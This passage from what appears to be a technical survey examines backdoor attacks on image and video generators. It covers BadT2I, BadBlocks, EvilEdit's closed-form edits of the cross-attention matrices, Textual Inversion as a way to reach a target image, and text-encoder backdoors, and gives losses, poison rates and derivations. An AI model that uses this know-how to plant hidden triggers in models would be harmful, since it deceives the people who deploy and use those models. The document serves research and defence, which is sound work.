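Zhai and colleagues keep the original model's behaviour as the standard. Their framework, BadT2I, includes a backdoor that puts a small picture in the top-left corner of an otherwise normal image. The training program pastes this patch into ordinary pictures, encodes each result as a latent $z_p$ and pairs it with the picture's caption plus the trigger. The backdoor term is the usual noise loss on these pairs. The second term compares the model with a frozen copy of the original denoiser, $\hat\epsilon$:

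$$L_{\text{Pix}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_{p,t},t,c^{+})-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ balances the two goals, and Zhai and colleagues set it to 0.5. At the start of training the two denoisers are identical, so the second term is zero and doesn't affect the weights. It starts to affect them only when the backdoor term has changed the model's responses to clean prompts. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' penalty, the second term lets the weights change in any way that doesn't affect those responses. It needs captioned pictures, but a general collection from the web is enough.

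The patches were 128 pixels square in an image 512 pixels square, so they covered a sixteenth of the area. Zhai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 2,000 steps with 16 examples each, which took less than two hours on four A100 GPUs. The trigger was an invisible character. They then trained a classifier to recognise tampered images and used it to measure success:

| Patch | Attack success rate | FID on clean prompts | Change in FID |
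|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 12.97 | – |
| Detailed landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 | +0.03 |
| Smiling face drawn in lines | 88.5% | 13.30 | +0.33 |
| The letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 | +0.47 |

The FID scores come from 10,000 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that was not used in training. They are therefore better evidence about ordinary use than the scores in *VillanDiffusion*. The most detailed patch raised FID the least. Similarly, in the BadDiffusion experiments, the picture of a hat did less harm than a simple box. This could be chance, since the differences are small and there is only one result per patch, but it doesn't support the idea that intricate pictures damage the model more.

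Zhai and colleagues also compared their loss with plain training on a mixture of clean and patched pictures, running both for 4,000 steps. They varied $\lambda$ for their loss and the share of patched pictures for plain training. With the frozen copy, FID was always better and barely changed with $\lambda$. The patches were also more accurate, with a lower MSE throughout. However, training well past the point where the patch had settled slightly reduced the quality of clean images.

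| | Chou and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Whole picture | Whole picture | Patch in the corner |
| Protection of clean prompts | Ordinary training on captioned pictures | Penalty on weight changes | Comparison with a frozen copy |
| What counts as normal | The fine-tuning dataset | The original weights | The original model's predictions |
| Extra data needed | Captioned pictures | None | Captioned pictures |
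| Parts trained | LoRA on the denoiser | Denoiser and text encoder | Denoiser |
| Reported training | 50,000 steps of one example | 15 minutes on four GPUs | 2,000 steps of 16 examples |

These results don't allow a ranking. Zhai and colleagues have the most convincing measurements for clean prompts, but their task was easier, because adding a patch in one corner requires much less change than replacing the entire image. A frozen copy might protect clean prompts equally well when the target is a whole picture, but the patch results don't show whether it would.

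### Planting a picture to prove ownership

Zhao and colleagues planted their QR code so that a model's owner could detect unlicensed use. Someone who builds a paid service on an openly published model, in breach of its licence, usually gives outsiders no access to the weights, but the owner can still send the service a prompt. If "[V]" produces the agreed QR code, the service is very probably running the owner's model or one derived from it, because an unrelated model would be very unlikely to draw that code by accident. Researchers call such a hidden sign of ownership a watermark, although it marks the model and not its ordinary pictures.

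Fine-tuning takes about 15 minutes, so an owner has time to plant a different picture in each copy of a model. Zhao and colleagues compare these pictures to serial numbers and suggest using them to trace which customer leaked or misused a model.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking Diffusion Model*, propose a second design, in which the trigger is a made-up word that the owner adds to an ordinary prompt. They fine-tuned an entire latent diffusion model, whose text encoder is the language model BERT, on captioned pictures from COCO. By default, a tenth of the training pairs combined a caption containing "ikun" with a fixed cartoonish picture. The rest were ordinary pairs, which keep the model responding normally to clean prompts, as Chou and colleagues' first term does.

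In the simpler version, NaiveWM, the trigger word works anywhere in the prompt. In the other, FixedWM, it works only after the second word, so a stranger who comes across the word is less likely to set off the watermark. FixedWM failed when Liu and colleagues trained the model only on clean captions and captions with the word in the right place. To teach the model the position, they had to add captions with the word elsewhere, paired with ordinary pictures.

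They also varied the share of watermark pairs. The table gives the FID for prompts without the trigger:

| Share of watermark pairs | NaiveWM | FixedWM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 5% | 28.9 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 29.5 | 31.7 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| 50% | 62.3 | 36.6 |
| 100% | 262.9 | 232.9 |

Up to a share of 20%, the damage was modest. At 100%, every picture contained the watermark, with or without the trigger, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' unprotected training the target did not take over clean prompts. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' triggered prompts consist mostly of ordinary captions. If every caption leads to the same picture, training does not teach the model that the picture depends on one odd word.

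The watermark was only roughly accurate. The MSE between the original picture and the generated ones was 0.118 for NaiveWM and 0.121 for FixedWM, compared with 0.208 and 0.236 for the unmarked model, so training removed less than half of the error. The generated pictures shared the main elements of the original, including grey hair with a centre parting, overalls and a basketball. That may be enough to recognise a model, since no ordinary prompt would include this combination, but it is far less exact than the pixel-level copy that a QR code requires. A larger share of watermark pairs lowered the MSE but also reduced quality, as the table shows.

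Both designs have weaknesses as evidence of ownership. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who knows about the watermark could erase it with existing personalisation methods. A copier could also plant a second picture and claim to be the real owner. Because planting a picture is quick, its presence shows only that someone once controlled the weights. An owner would need a dated record of the trigger and the picture to settle who planted one first.

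### Where in the network the link sits

When the text encoder is frozen, the trigger can reach the denoiser only through cross-attention. Zhai and colleagues plotted how strongly the trigger influenced each part of the image in their patch backdoor, and its attention was concentrated on the corner with the patch. The plot doesn't show which weights changed to make the trigger act there.

The denoiser in most of these experiments is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the latent grid in several stages, and its second half expands it again in upsampling blocks. A typical block contains ResNet layers, which process neighbouring positions together, transformer blocks, which include the cross-attention, and normalisation layers, which rescale the values. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) froze nearly the whole network and trained only selected parts of the upsampling half, which held 18 million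 of the model's 1,066 million parameters, or under 2%. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, triggered prompts produced the target in more than 99.8% of cases by the paper's similarity criteria. On the v1.5 model, FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78.

The last upsampling block was especially important. Training more blocks didn't make the backdoor more reliable, and training too many weakened it. No single type of layer was sufficient. Wu and colleagues report in the text that normalisation layers and transformer blocks together were enough for the backdoor to work, with some loss of image quality, and that ResNet layers mainly preserved quality. In a figure caption, however, they give ResNet layers and transformer blocks as the minimum. Both versions include the transformer blocks, as expected, because the prompt enters there.

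When Wu and colleagues trained the whole U-Net instead, the normalisation layers changed most, followed by the ResNet layers and then the transformer blocks. The sizes of these changes do not show where the picture is stored, because a large change to a weight need not have a large effect. Successfully training one small part shows that it can hold the link, but a backdoor trained through the full network may be spread much more widely.

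A small part of the denoiser also seems to have limited room to store the picture. When less than 10% of the training data carried the backdoor, the model still responded to the trigger but had trouble producing high-resolution targets, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of a single block. A concept-level backdoor would probably be less affected because it has no new picture to store.

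Some comparisons in *BadBlocks* need caution. Wu and colleagues report that a backdoor trained through the whole U-Net worsened FID by 73.4% at the same poison rate, but Zhai and colleagues, who also trained the U-Net, saw FID rise by at most 3.6%. The larger increase may therefore be due more to how that particular model was trained than to the number of weights involved. Wu and colleagues also list *VillanDiffusion* as altering every parameter, including those in the text encoder, although Chou and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and used a small LoRA.

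Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEDiff*, likewise found that planting a backdoor affects a model unevenly. The training signal built up abnormally in certain weights, which they call the enrichment phenomenon, and only a limited subset of the denoising steps was critical for planting the backdoor. By exploiting the redundancy in both the weights and the steps, they made planting up to 15 times faster and reduced memory use by 82%.

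*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) suggests that the decisive steps come before the end of denoising. It tested backdoors with image triggers in models trained on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, and confined the trigger to one segment of the process. At the beginning or in the middle, the trigger often produced the target, but near the end it largely failed, whatever its size. This fits the usual order of denoising, in which structure forms first and detail later. By the last steps, too little noise remains to replace one picture with another. These were small models with triggers in the image, so the exact boundaries may not carry over to Stable Diffusion.

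A trigger's effects last much longer than the steps that matter for planting it. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* compares triggered and clean runs of several backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.5, including BadT2I and the accelerated attack from *STEDiff*. The runs remained distinguishable throughout denoising, in the cross-attention, the latents and the predicted noise. Each step starts from the latent the previous step produced, so an early difference persists even if later steps add nothing to it.

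### Newer kinds of image and video model

All of these fixed-picture results come from U-Net models. As of December 2026, no published test appears to show a text trigger making a diffusion transformer, an autoregressive image model or a video model reproduce one fixed image. The closest experiments have different targets.

Existing work on diffusion transformers mostly leaves the denoiser unchanged. Chen and colleagues altered only the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 and described their targets in words. Defence research has begun to cover these models, and *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) includes both U-Nets and diffusion transformers. Comparisons that involve fixed pictures still rely on the older attacks. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) uses BadT2I's patch and a whole picture planted with *VillanDiffusion*. *Semantic-level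 Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses *VillanDiffusion* as one of its baselines on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and XL.

In theory, a transformer should be able to learn a fixed picture just as a U-Net can. Stable Diffusion 3 mixes picture and noise as $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, and its denoiser predicts the difference $v = \epsilon - z_0$. If the trigger goes with a single latent $z^{*}$, the best prediction is

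$$v^{*} = \frac{z_t - z^{*}}{t}$$

and the implied picture, $z_t - t\,v^{*}$, is again $z^{*}$ for every seed. The derivation says nothing about how much the training would harm clean prompts. The findings about upsampling blocks don't transfer either, because these transformers have no such blocks.

Autoregressive models generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small piece of visual content, and predict every token from the prompt $y$ and the tokens before it:

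$$p(x \mid y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y)$$

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, present what they describe as the first backdoor in such models. They tested Liquid and Janus-Pro, which produce both text and images. Their targets are symbols, logos and scenes that appear within an otherwise ordinary picture, for example on a poster at a bus shelter. These targets fall between a patch and a concept, because a symbol has a definite design but no fixed position or size.

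In one version of the attack, 100 of 10,000 training pairs had the trigger in the text and the target symbol in the picture. According to an automatic classifier, Janus-Pro then produced a rainbow flag in 80% to 86% of cases when the prompt contained the trigger, an anarchy symbol in about 75% and a stylised pear logo in about 40%. Clean prompts produced these symbols in at most 2% of cases. The flag and the anarchy symbol are common images that were probably in the model's earlier training data, whereas the pear logo may not have been. If so, the pear's lower rate would fit the expectation that unfamiliar visual detail is harder to plant, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

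In the other version, Braun and colleagues controlled the training and used a frozen copy of the model, as Zhai and colleagues had done. They trained the model's token probabilities for a triggered prompt to match the frozen copy's probabilities for a prompt that named the target. Half of the time, they matched the two on a clean prompt instead. Image quality stayed close to the original in both versions, but Liquid became worse at recognising the objects in a picture. Its score on POPE, which tests this ability, fell from about 77 to between 72 and 75 after data poisoning. Janus-Pro, which keeps image understanding and generation more separate, barely changed. FID alone can therefore miss part of the damage to a model that uses the same weights for several tasks.

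A fixed picture would be a natural target for an autoregressive model. If the training data always pairs the trigger with one token sequence, the correct next token is certain at each position, and a perfectly trained model would repeat the sequence. But even with a 99.9% chance of the right token at each of 1,000 positions, only about 37% of outputs would match the whole sequence, although a few wrong tokens might hardly be visible.

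In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) planted what they call the first backdoor in text-to-video models, using LaVie and Open-Sora. They trained the denoiser on a mixture of clean and triggered examples and left the text encoder frozen. Triggered prompts produced the requested scene with an addition that played out over time, such as an offensive word split between frames, a background object that turned into another, or a gradual change of style. Human viewers found the intended addition in 80% to 94% of the sampled videos. Each target video was made to fit its own prompt, so the model never had to reproduce a particular clip or frame.

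One reason to avoid fixed targets, according to Wang and colleagues, is that a picture unrelated to the prompt is easy to catch by checking whether the two match. This may help explain why newer attacks have moved away from whole-image targets. *BadAction* (2026) extends backdoors to interactive video, where the trigger lies in the user's control signals instead of the prompt. It also mentions BadDreamer, another attack on video models, which is aimed at systems that simulate driving scenes.

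## Turning the picture into a text embedding and binding the trigger to it

Training the denoiser on a target image adds new detail to the part of the model that draws. An indirect method relies on what the denoiser can already draw. The attacker first searches for a text embedding that makes the unchanged model produce the target, then makes the trigger act like that embedding. Binding the trigger can take as little as one second. The search takes longer, and the embedding it finds limits how closely the backdoor can match the target image.

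### Searching for the embedding

The usual search method, Textual Inversion, comes from *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022). It was designed for harmless uses, such as generating pictures of a favourite toy in new settings from three to five photographs. Because words can't describe the toy precisely enough, the method adds a made-up word, $S_*$, to the model's vocabulary and looks for a vector that makes the word mean that toy.

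This vector enters near the start of the text encoder. The encoder first looks up one vector for each token in a dictionary. A transformer then processes these word vectors together and outputs the text embedding, which steers the denoiser. Textual Inversion keeps all the weights fixed and adjusts only $v$, the word vector of $S_*$:

$$v_{*} = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y,v)) - \epsilon\rVert_2^2\right]$$

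Here $z$ is the latent of one of the photographs, $y$ is a neutral sentence such as "a photo of $S_*$", and $c(y,v)$ is the text embedding of that sentence. This is the ordinary training loss, except that only $v$ is updated. Gal and colleagues initialized $v$ to the vector of a related word, such as "cat", and ran 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two GPUs.

If there is only one photograph, the noise predictions should ideally lead to the same latent from every seed, just as when training the denoiser. But the weights are fixed here, so the search can only find responses the denoiser can already produce. If none of them reproduces the photograph, the search ends on an approximation.

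### How much of a picture the vectors can hold

Comparing the sizes of the embedding and the latent gives a rough limit on which pictures an embedding can reproduce. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, a word vector has 768 numbers and the latent has 16,384. For a given starting noise, the finished latent depends smoothly on the word vector, so a single word vector can reach at most a 768-dimensional set of latents in a 16,384-dimensional space, and most latents lie outside that set. The latents of photographs are far from arbitrary, so a good match may still exist, but it isn't guaranteed. The complete text embedding has 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers. This is more than the latent has, so the comparison doesn't rule out an exact copy when the complete embedding is used.

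Gal and colleagues' method, which learns a single word vector, captured details that people's written descriptions missed, such as the colour pattern of a teapot, but its outputs were variations on the teapot rather than copies of a photograph. They list precise shapes as a weakness and say that the method may capture only the "semantic" essence of a subject. By CLIP similarity, the outputs were about as close to the photographs as the photographs were to each other, but they warn that this measure is not very sensitive to shape.

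Using two or three word vectors did not clearly improve results on that measure and made the subject harder to place in new scenes. In general, vectors far from those of real words reproduced the subject more closely but reduced the influence of the rest of the prompt. This is a drawback for someone who wants to show the toy on a beach, but it matters much less if the goal is to produce the same picture whatever the prompt.

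A single vector also runs out of capacity when it has to represent several subjects. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts backdoors into the word vector itself. For example, the publisher of a vector for the Eiffel Tower can make it produce a red teapot whenever the prompt also contains "on fire", to stop people using it to fake a picture of a disaster. With one censored phrase per vector, human inspectors found that at least 99% of the outputs avoided the censored content, compared with 2% to 23% for ordinary vectors. This rate counts any harmless picture as a success, so it doesn't measure how well the teapot was reproduced.

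When Wu and colleagues used one vector for three triggers, each with a different target, the targets began to blend, and an alarm clock and an elephant statue took on the shape of the teapot. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the vector's limited capacity, which forces the search towards an average of all the images. They used two images for each target, so even without blending, the result would have been a recognisable object but not necessarily a particular photograph.

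More vectors can hold more detail. *Smaller is Better* (2026), which uses image generators to compress short videos, found that four optimised word vectors could rebuild an image nearly as well as an embedding of a whole sentence. Simplifying the sentence embedding with a low-rank approximation gave abstract pictures without fine detail.

The strongest evidence that an embedding can hold a whole picture comes from *Finding DoRI*, a study of memorisation by Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025). They skipped the text encoder and adjusted all 59,136 numbers of the text embedding directly. They did this for 100 photographs from COCO, running 1,000 steps for each and leaving the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4 unchanged. All five images they generated from each embedding had a copy-detection score above 0.7, the study's threshold for a memorised image, and the examples were almost perfect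 copies.

The number of search steps depended on what the model already contained. The search took about ten steps for pictures the model had memorised, up to 200 for pictures it had generated, and about 500 for ordinary photographs. After 50 steps, searches for ordinary photographs produced only images with similar content, with an average score of 0.48.

The successful embeddings were also unusually long. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured the length of the text embeddings of 400,000 captions and found nearly all of them close to 250. Searching for an embedding that copied an ordinary photograph pushed the length far above that. When they capped it at 280, the most they could reach with any sequence of real tokens, the search still worked but took 2,000 steps. With a cap of 220, near the lower limit for real tokens, it took 10,000. An embedding of normal length can therefore reproduce a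 photograph, although there may be no prompt a user could type to produce that embedding. A backdoor connects a typed trigger to such an embedding.

### Binding the trigger to a new word or to old ones

The simplest way to connect the trigger to the picture is through a dictionary entry. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that personalisation methods become backdoor methods when the words and the photographs don't match. For example, training on photographs of one particular Chow Chow paired with "beautiful car" makes the phrase produce that dog. They wanted to target a specific individual because a picture of a particular politician can do more harm than one of just any person.

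Researchers have compared two ways of binding the trigger to the picture. Textual Inversion adds the trigger to the dictionary as a new entry with its own vector. Even "beautiful car" can be one entry, separate from "beautiful" and "car". DreamBooth, a personalisation method, fine-tunes the denoiser and leaves the text encoder unchanged, so the encoder still reads the trigger as a series of existing tokens. The trigger keeps its old embedding, and the denoiser learns a new response to it.

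Huang and colleagues used four to six photographs of each target. They tested two triggers, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", with five kinds of target object, and generated 100 images for each combination. The figures for clean prompts are averages for each of seven kinds of object, and FID measures the distance from the original model's own images:

| | Original model | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth |
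|---|---|---|---|
| What training changes | – | One new word vector | The denoiser |
| Attack success rate | – | 99–100% | 44–100% |
| Clean prompts that gave the right kind of object | 94–100% | 99–100% | 6–54% |
| FID on clean prompts | 6.0–18.0 | 5.9–17.2 | 65.8–95.0 |

If only a new vector changes, a clean prompt, which doesn't contain the new entry, passes through the same model as before and gives the same picture from the same seed. The small differences between the first two columns are then due to chance. DreamBooth changed the denoiser, and normal output largely collapsed.

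The backdoor did the most damage to clean prompts that resembled the trigger. When the trigger was "[V] fridge", the prompt "a photo of a fridge" produced a fridge at most 2% of the time. The clean and triggered prompts have similar embeddings, so a change meant for one also affects the other. Huang and colleagues also use this overlap to explain the attack's lower success rate. The denoiser already associates part of the trigger with fridges, so a triggered prompt sometimes produces a fridge instead of the target.

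A new entry can still interact with the words around it. After Huang and colleagues taught the model that "[V]" meant a specific drinks can, "[V] car" produced cars with the can's texture. Longer entries such as "[V] dog" and "beautiful car" avoided this problem, and their separate words kept their normal meanings.

Huang and colleagues suggest that one photograph may be enough, but their main tests used several. They also varied how many images in a set of six showed the target dog, filling the rest with ordinary images of the object named in the trigger. With one or two images of the dog, the success rate was at most 2% for either method. With six, it was 100% for Textual Inversion and 77% or 100% for DreamBooth, depending on the trigger. These results show the effect of contradictory examples, but not how well a single photograph works without them.

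Their test of success also checks only the kind of object, using CLIP to decide whether an output looks more like, say, a dog or a car. A picture of any dog passes, so the 99% success rate for Textual Inversion doesn't show that the model drew the right dog, let alone reproduced one of the photographs.

### Editing the projection matrices

Another way to bind a trigger is to change how the denoiser processes it. In cross-attention, the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn each vector of the text embedding into a key and a value. If the trigger gets the same key and value as the target, the denoiser responds to both in the same way. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) computes new matrices that produce this match, without training the model.

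For each of these matrices $W$, the edited version $W^{*}$ minimises

$$\lVert W^{*}c_{tr} - Wc_{ta}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W^{*}-W\rVert_F^2$$

where $c_{tr}$ is the embedding of the trigger and $c_{ta}$ that of the target. The first term is small when the new matrix treats the trigger as the old one treated the target. The second adds up the squared changes to all the entries, and the penalty $\lambda$ sets its weight. The formula treats each phrase as one vector, whereas a real phrase has a vector for each of its tokens.

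Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(W^{*}c_{tr} - Wc_{ta})\,c_{tr}^{T} + \lambda\,(W^{*}-W) = 0$$

and collecting the terms that contain $W^{*}$ gives the solution:

$$W^{*} = \left(Wc_{ta}c_{tr}^{T} + \lambda W\right)\left(c_{tr}c_{tr}^{T} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

This is the exact minimum, so there is no need for gradual training. Rearranging it makes the change easier to see:

$$W^{*} = W + \frac{W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^{T}}{\lambda+\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2}$$

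Apart from the $\lambda$ in the denominator, this is the smallest change that moves one embedding's projection by a chosen amount, as in the simplified case of training the denoiser. The projection of any other embedding $c$ shifts in proportion to its overlap with the trigger, $c_{tr}^{T}c$.

For example, let $W$ be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Let the trigger be $(1,0)$, the target $(0,1)$ and the penalty 1. Then

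$$W^{*} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix sends the trigger to $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between its old position and the target. With a penalty of 0.01, it sends the trigger to about $(0.01, 0.99)$, almost exactly the target. In both cases $(0,1)$ stays where it was, because it is orthogonal to the trigger.

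The edit does change a word that overlaps with the trigger. Suppose the word's embedding is $(0.6, 0.8)$. With a penalty of 1, the edit moves it to $(0.3, 1.1)$, and with a penalty of 0.01, to about $(0.01, 1.39)$. Lowering the penalty therefore strengthens the backdoor but does more damage to related words.

This is a practical problem when the trigger is a phrase such as "beautiful cat". The single words "beautiful" and "cat" should keep their meanings, but each probably has an embedding similar to that of the phrase. Wang and colleagues therefore add a list of protected words, made up of the trigger's own tokens. If $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the embeddings of the protected words, the objective becomes

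$$\lVert W^{*}c_{tr} - Wc_{ta}\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W^{*}c_i - Wc_i\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W^{*}-W\rVert_F^2$$

and the solution is

$$W^{*} = \left(Wc_{ta}c_{tr}^{T} + \sum_i Wc_ic_i^{T} + \lambda W\right)\left(c_{tr}c_{tr}^{T} + \sum_i c_ic_i^{T} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

In their examples, "cat" and "beautiful" could each set off the backdoor without the list of protected words, but both gave normal pictures once the list was used. A single-token trigger doesn't need the list.

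Protecting one word can move others, as the small example shows. With $(0.6, 0.8)$ protected and a penalty of 0.01, the trigger goes to about $(0.02, 0.98)$ and the protected word stays near its old position, at $(0.59, 0.81)$. But $(0,1)$, which had not moved before, now goes to about $(0.73, 0.27)$. In two dimensions, two such requirements determine the whole matrix, leaving no freedom to preserve anything else. The real matrices have 768 input dimensions, so the conflict is much milder, but the list still protects only the words on it.

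The penalty limits this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000 and used 1 as the default. At 0.001 the model's normal behaviour broke down completely, while the success rate was much less sensitive to the penalty. Protected words are a likely reason for this. The embeddings of "cat" and "beautiful cat" are similar, so to send them to different places the matrix has to magnify the small difference between them, and it then magnifies the same difference in every other prompt. In the small example, protecting $(0.9, 0.44)$ with a negligible penalty sends $(0,1)$ to about $(2.0, -1.0)$.

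The edit changes 19.2 million parameters, or 2.2% of the denoiser, and takes about a second. Wang and colleagues also planted five backdoors in one model and still had a success rate of 99.5%. But each additional backdoor moved the model's clean output further from the original, and they expect that too many backdoors would make the model unusable.

### Related uses of the same algebra

The closed-form edit started as a way to correct image generators. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced it to change a model's default associations, for instance to reduce gender bias. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) extended it to edit many concepts at once while preserving a second list of concepts, and could compute the new matrices in under a minute. EvilEdit's protected words serve the same purpose as that second list. Closed-form edits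 are still used to remove unwanted content. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes two among its baselines because they need no retraining and don't depend on one architecture.

Later attacks try to reduce the side effects. *REDEditing* (2025) restricts the edit to directions orthogonal to the model's existing knowledge. In the formula above, this means the change to the matrix should give zero when multiplied by the embeddings of ordinary concepts. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also treats planting a backdoor as a light edit of cross-attention, but makes the edit through distillation, a form of training, instead of a closed-form solution.

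### Using a photograph as the target

EvilEdit needs an embedding for its target. If the target is a word, the text encoder supplies one. For a target image, Wang and colleagues add a search based on Textual Inversion and call the result EvilEditVTA, for "visual target attack". With $z^{*}$ as the latent of the target image, the search is

$$c_{ta} = \arg\min_{c}\; \sum_{t}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z^{*}_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

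This formulation searches for the text embedding itself, as Kowalczuk and colleagues did, whereas Gal and colleagues searched for a word vector at the encoder's input. The edit then uses $c_{ta}$ as it would use the embedding of a word.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with "beautiful cat" as the trigger. The target was the word "zebra" for EvilEdit and a photograph of a zebra for EvilEditVTA. They compared them with BadT2I, with Huang and colleagues' personalisation attack and with an attack on the text encoder from Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*. FID and LPIPS refer to clean prompts:

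| Method | Attack success rate | FID | LPIPS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 16.16 | 0 | – |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 16.29 | 0.16 | 1 s |
| EvilEditVTA | 100% | 16.31 | 0.25 | 1 s, plus 301 s for the search |
| Struppek and colleagues | 98.4% | 17.11 | 0.20 | 64 s |
| Huang and colleagues | 69.8% | 21.06 | 0.51 | 144 s |
| BadT2I | 47.5% | 16.52 | 0.22 | 43,962 s |

Using a photograph instead of a word as the target left the success rate and the FID almost unchanged, but it added five minutes of searching and raised LPIPS from 0.16 to 0.25. Pictures from clean prompts were therefore about as good in both versions, but they differed more from the original model's pictures when the target was a photograph.

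The formula for the edit may explain the higher LPIPS, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this. The shift in any other embedding is proportional to $W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})$, so a target embedding far from ordinary ones causes larger side effects. The embeddings that Kowalczuk and colleagues found for ordinary photographs were far longer than those of captions. If the search for the zebra photograph ended on a similar embedding, it would disturb clean prompts more than the word "zebra" does.

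The table lists the personalisation attack as changing all 860 million parameters of the denoiser, which suggests that this was the DreamBooth version. The result therefore doesn't count against the Textual Inversion version, which is much more reliable. EvilEdit's success rate also depends on the test, and Lin and colleagues measured much lower rates in BackdoorDM with a cat as the target.

### What the zebra test leaves open

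EvilEditVTA's 100% success rate measures how often the model drew a zebra, not whether it copied the target photograph. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from "a photo of a beautiful cat" and used an image classifier to count those that showed a zebra, so any zebra passed, whatever its pose, background or stripes. The text version, which never used the photograph, also scored 100%.

The CLIP scores have the same limitation because they compare the outputs with text. They were slightly lower for the photograph (30.2) than for the word (31.1), which is consistent with either a faithful copy or a less typical zebra. A suitable test would compare the outputs with the photograph itself, using MSE or a copy-detection score, across many seeds and prompts. It would also help to choose a photograph whose content differs from what its usual description produces.

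The results on embeddings show that an exact copy is possible in principle, but not that it is likely here. Kowalczuk and colleagues needed about 500 steps to get near-copies, and they controlled the whole text embedding during generation. EvilEditVTA instead changes what the matrices do with the trigger. The words around the trigger and the empty positions after the end of the prompt still have their own keys and values. Even if $c_{ta}$ reproduced the photograph perfectly on its own, these other vectors could make the picture differ from it.

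That influence may be welcome to an attacker who wants the target to fit into different scenes. In their examples, Wang and colleagues place the trigger in prompts about a rooftop, a bench and a street full of people. They aim to make the output resemble the target image, so a recognisable zebra counts as a success. Resemblance would not be enough for an owner who needs a QR code that a phone can read, or for an attacker who wants one exact photograph.

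### Backdoors in the text encoder alone

An attacker can also leave the denoiser untouched and change the text encoder, so that it returns the target's embedding whenever it reads the trigger. Struppek and colleagues were the first to plant backdoors in image generators this way. They start with two copies of the encoder, a frozen one, $E$, and one for training, $\tilde E$, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'} d\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X} d\big(E(y_t),\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)$$

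In the first term, $w$ is a clean prompt, and both encoders should return the same embedding for it. In the second, $v\oplus t$ is a prompt with the trigger $t$, and $y_t$ is a target prompt, such as a description of the singer Rick Astley. The distance $d$ is the negative cosine similarity, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. Training needs only text because the loss uses no images.

The attack took about 100 seconds per backdoor, and an encoder with 32 backdoors still responded to each trigger. The trigger was usually a single character from another alphabet. In some cases part of the original prompt remained, and the attacker had to replace several characters to remove it.

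The denoiser still draws a different Rick Astley from each seed, because the target prompt fixes only the description. The encoder also can't add to what the denoiser has learned to draw. Struppek and colleagues note that the attack works for any concept that people can describe in words and the model can draw, but fails if the model never learned the concept.

These limits also apply to larger models. Stable Diffusion 3 combines the outputs of three text encoders: two versions of CLIP and a much larger language model, T5-XXL. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen and colleagues trained each encoder with nearly the same loss as Struppek and colleagues and then tested all combinations of altered and original encoders:

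| What the trigger changes | Smallest effective set of encoders | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole content of the picture | All three | 98% |
| One object | The larger CLIP | 100% |
| The style | Both CLIPs | 100% |
| An action | Both CLIPs | 76% |

Replacing the whole content was the hardest change to achieve by altering only a few encoders. With only the two CLIPs altered, the success rate was 70%, presumably because T5-XXL still passed on the original prompt. When all three encoders were altered, small LoRAs with 11.4 million parameters, 0.2% of the encoders' total, worked as well as full fine-tuning. For actions, the success rate was only 76% even with all three altered. Chen and colleagues suggest that relations between objects depend partly on how the denoiser composes the picture, which the encoders can't fully control.

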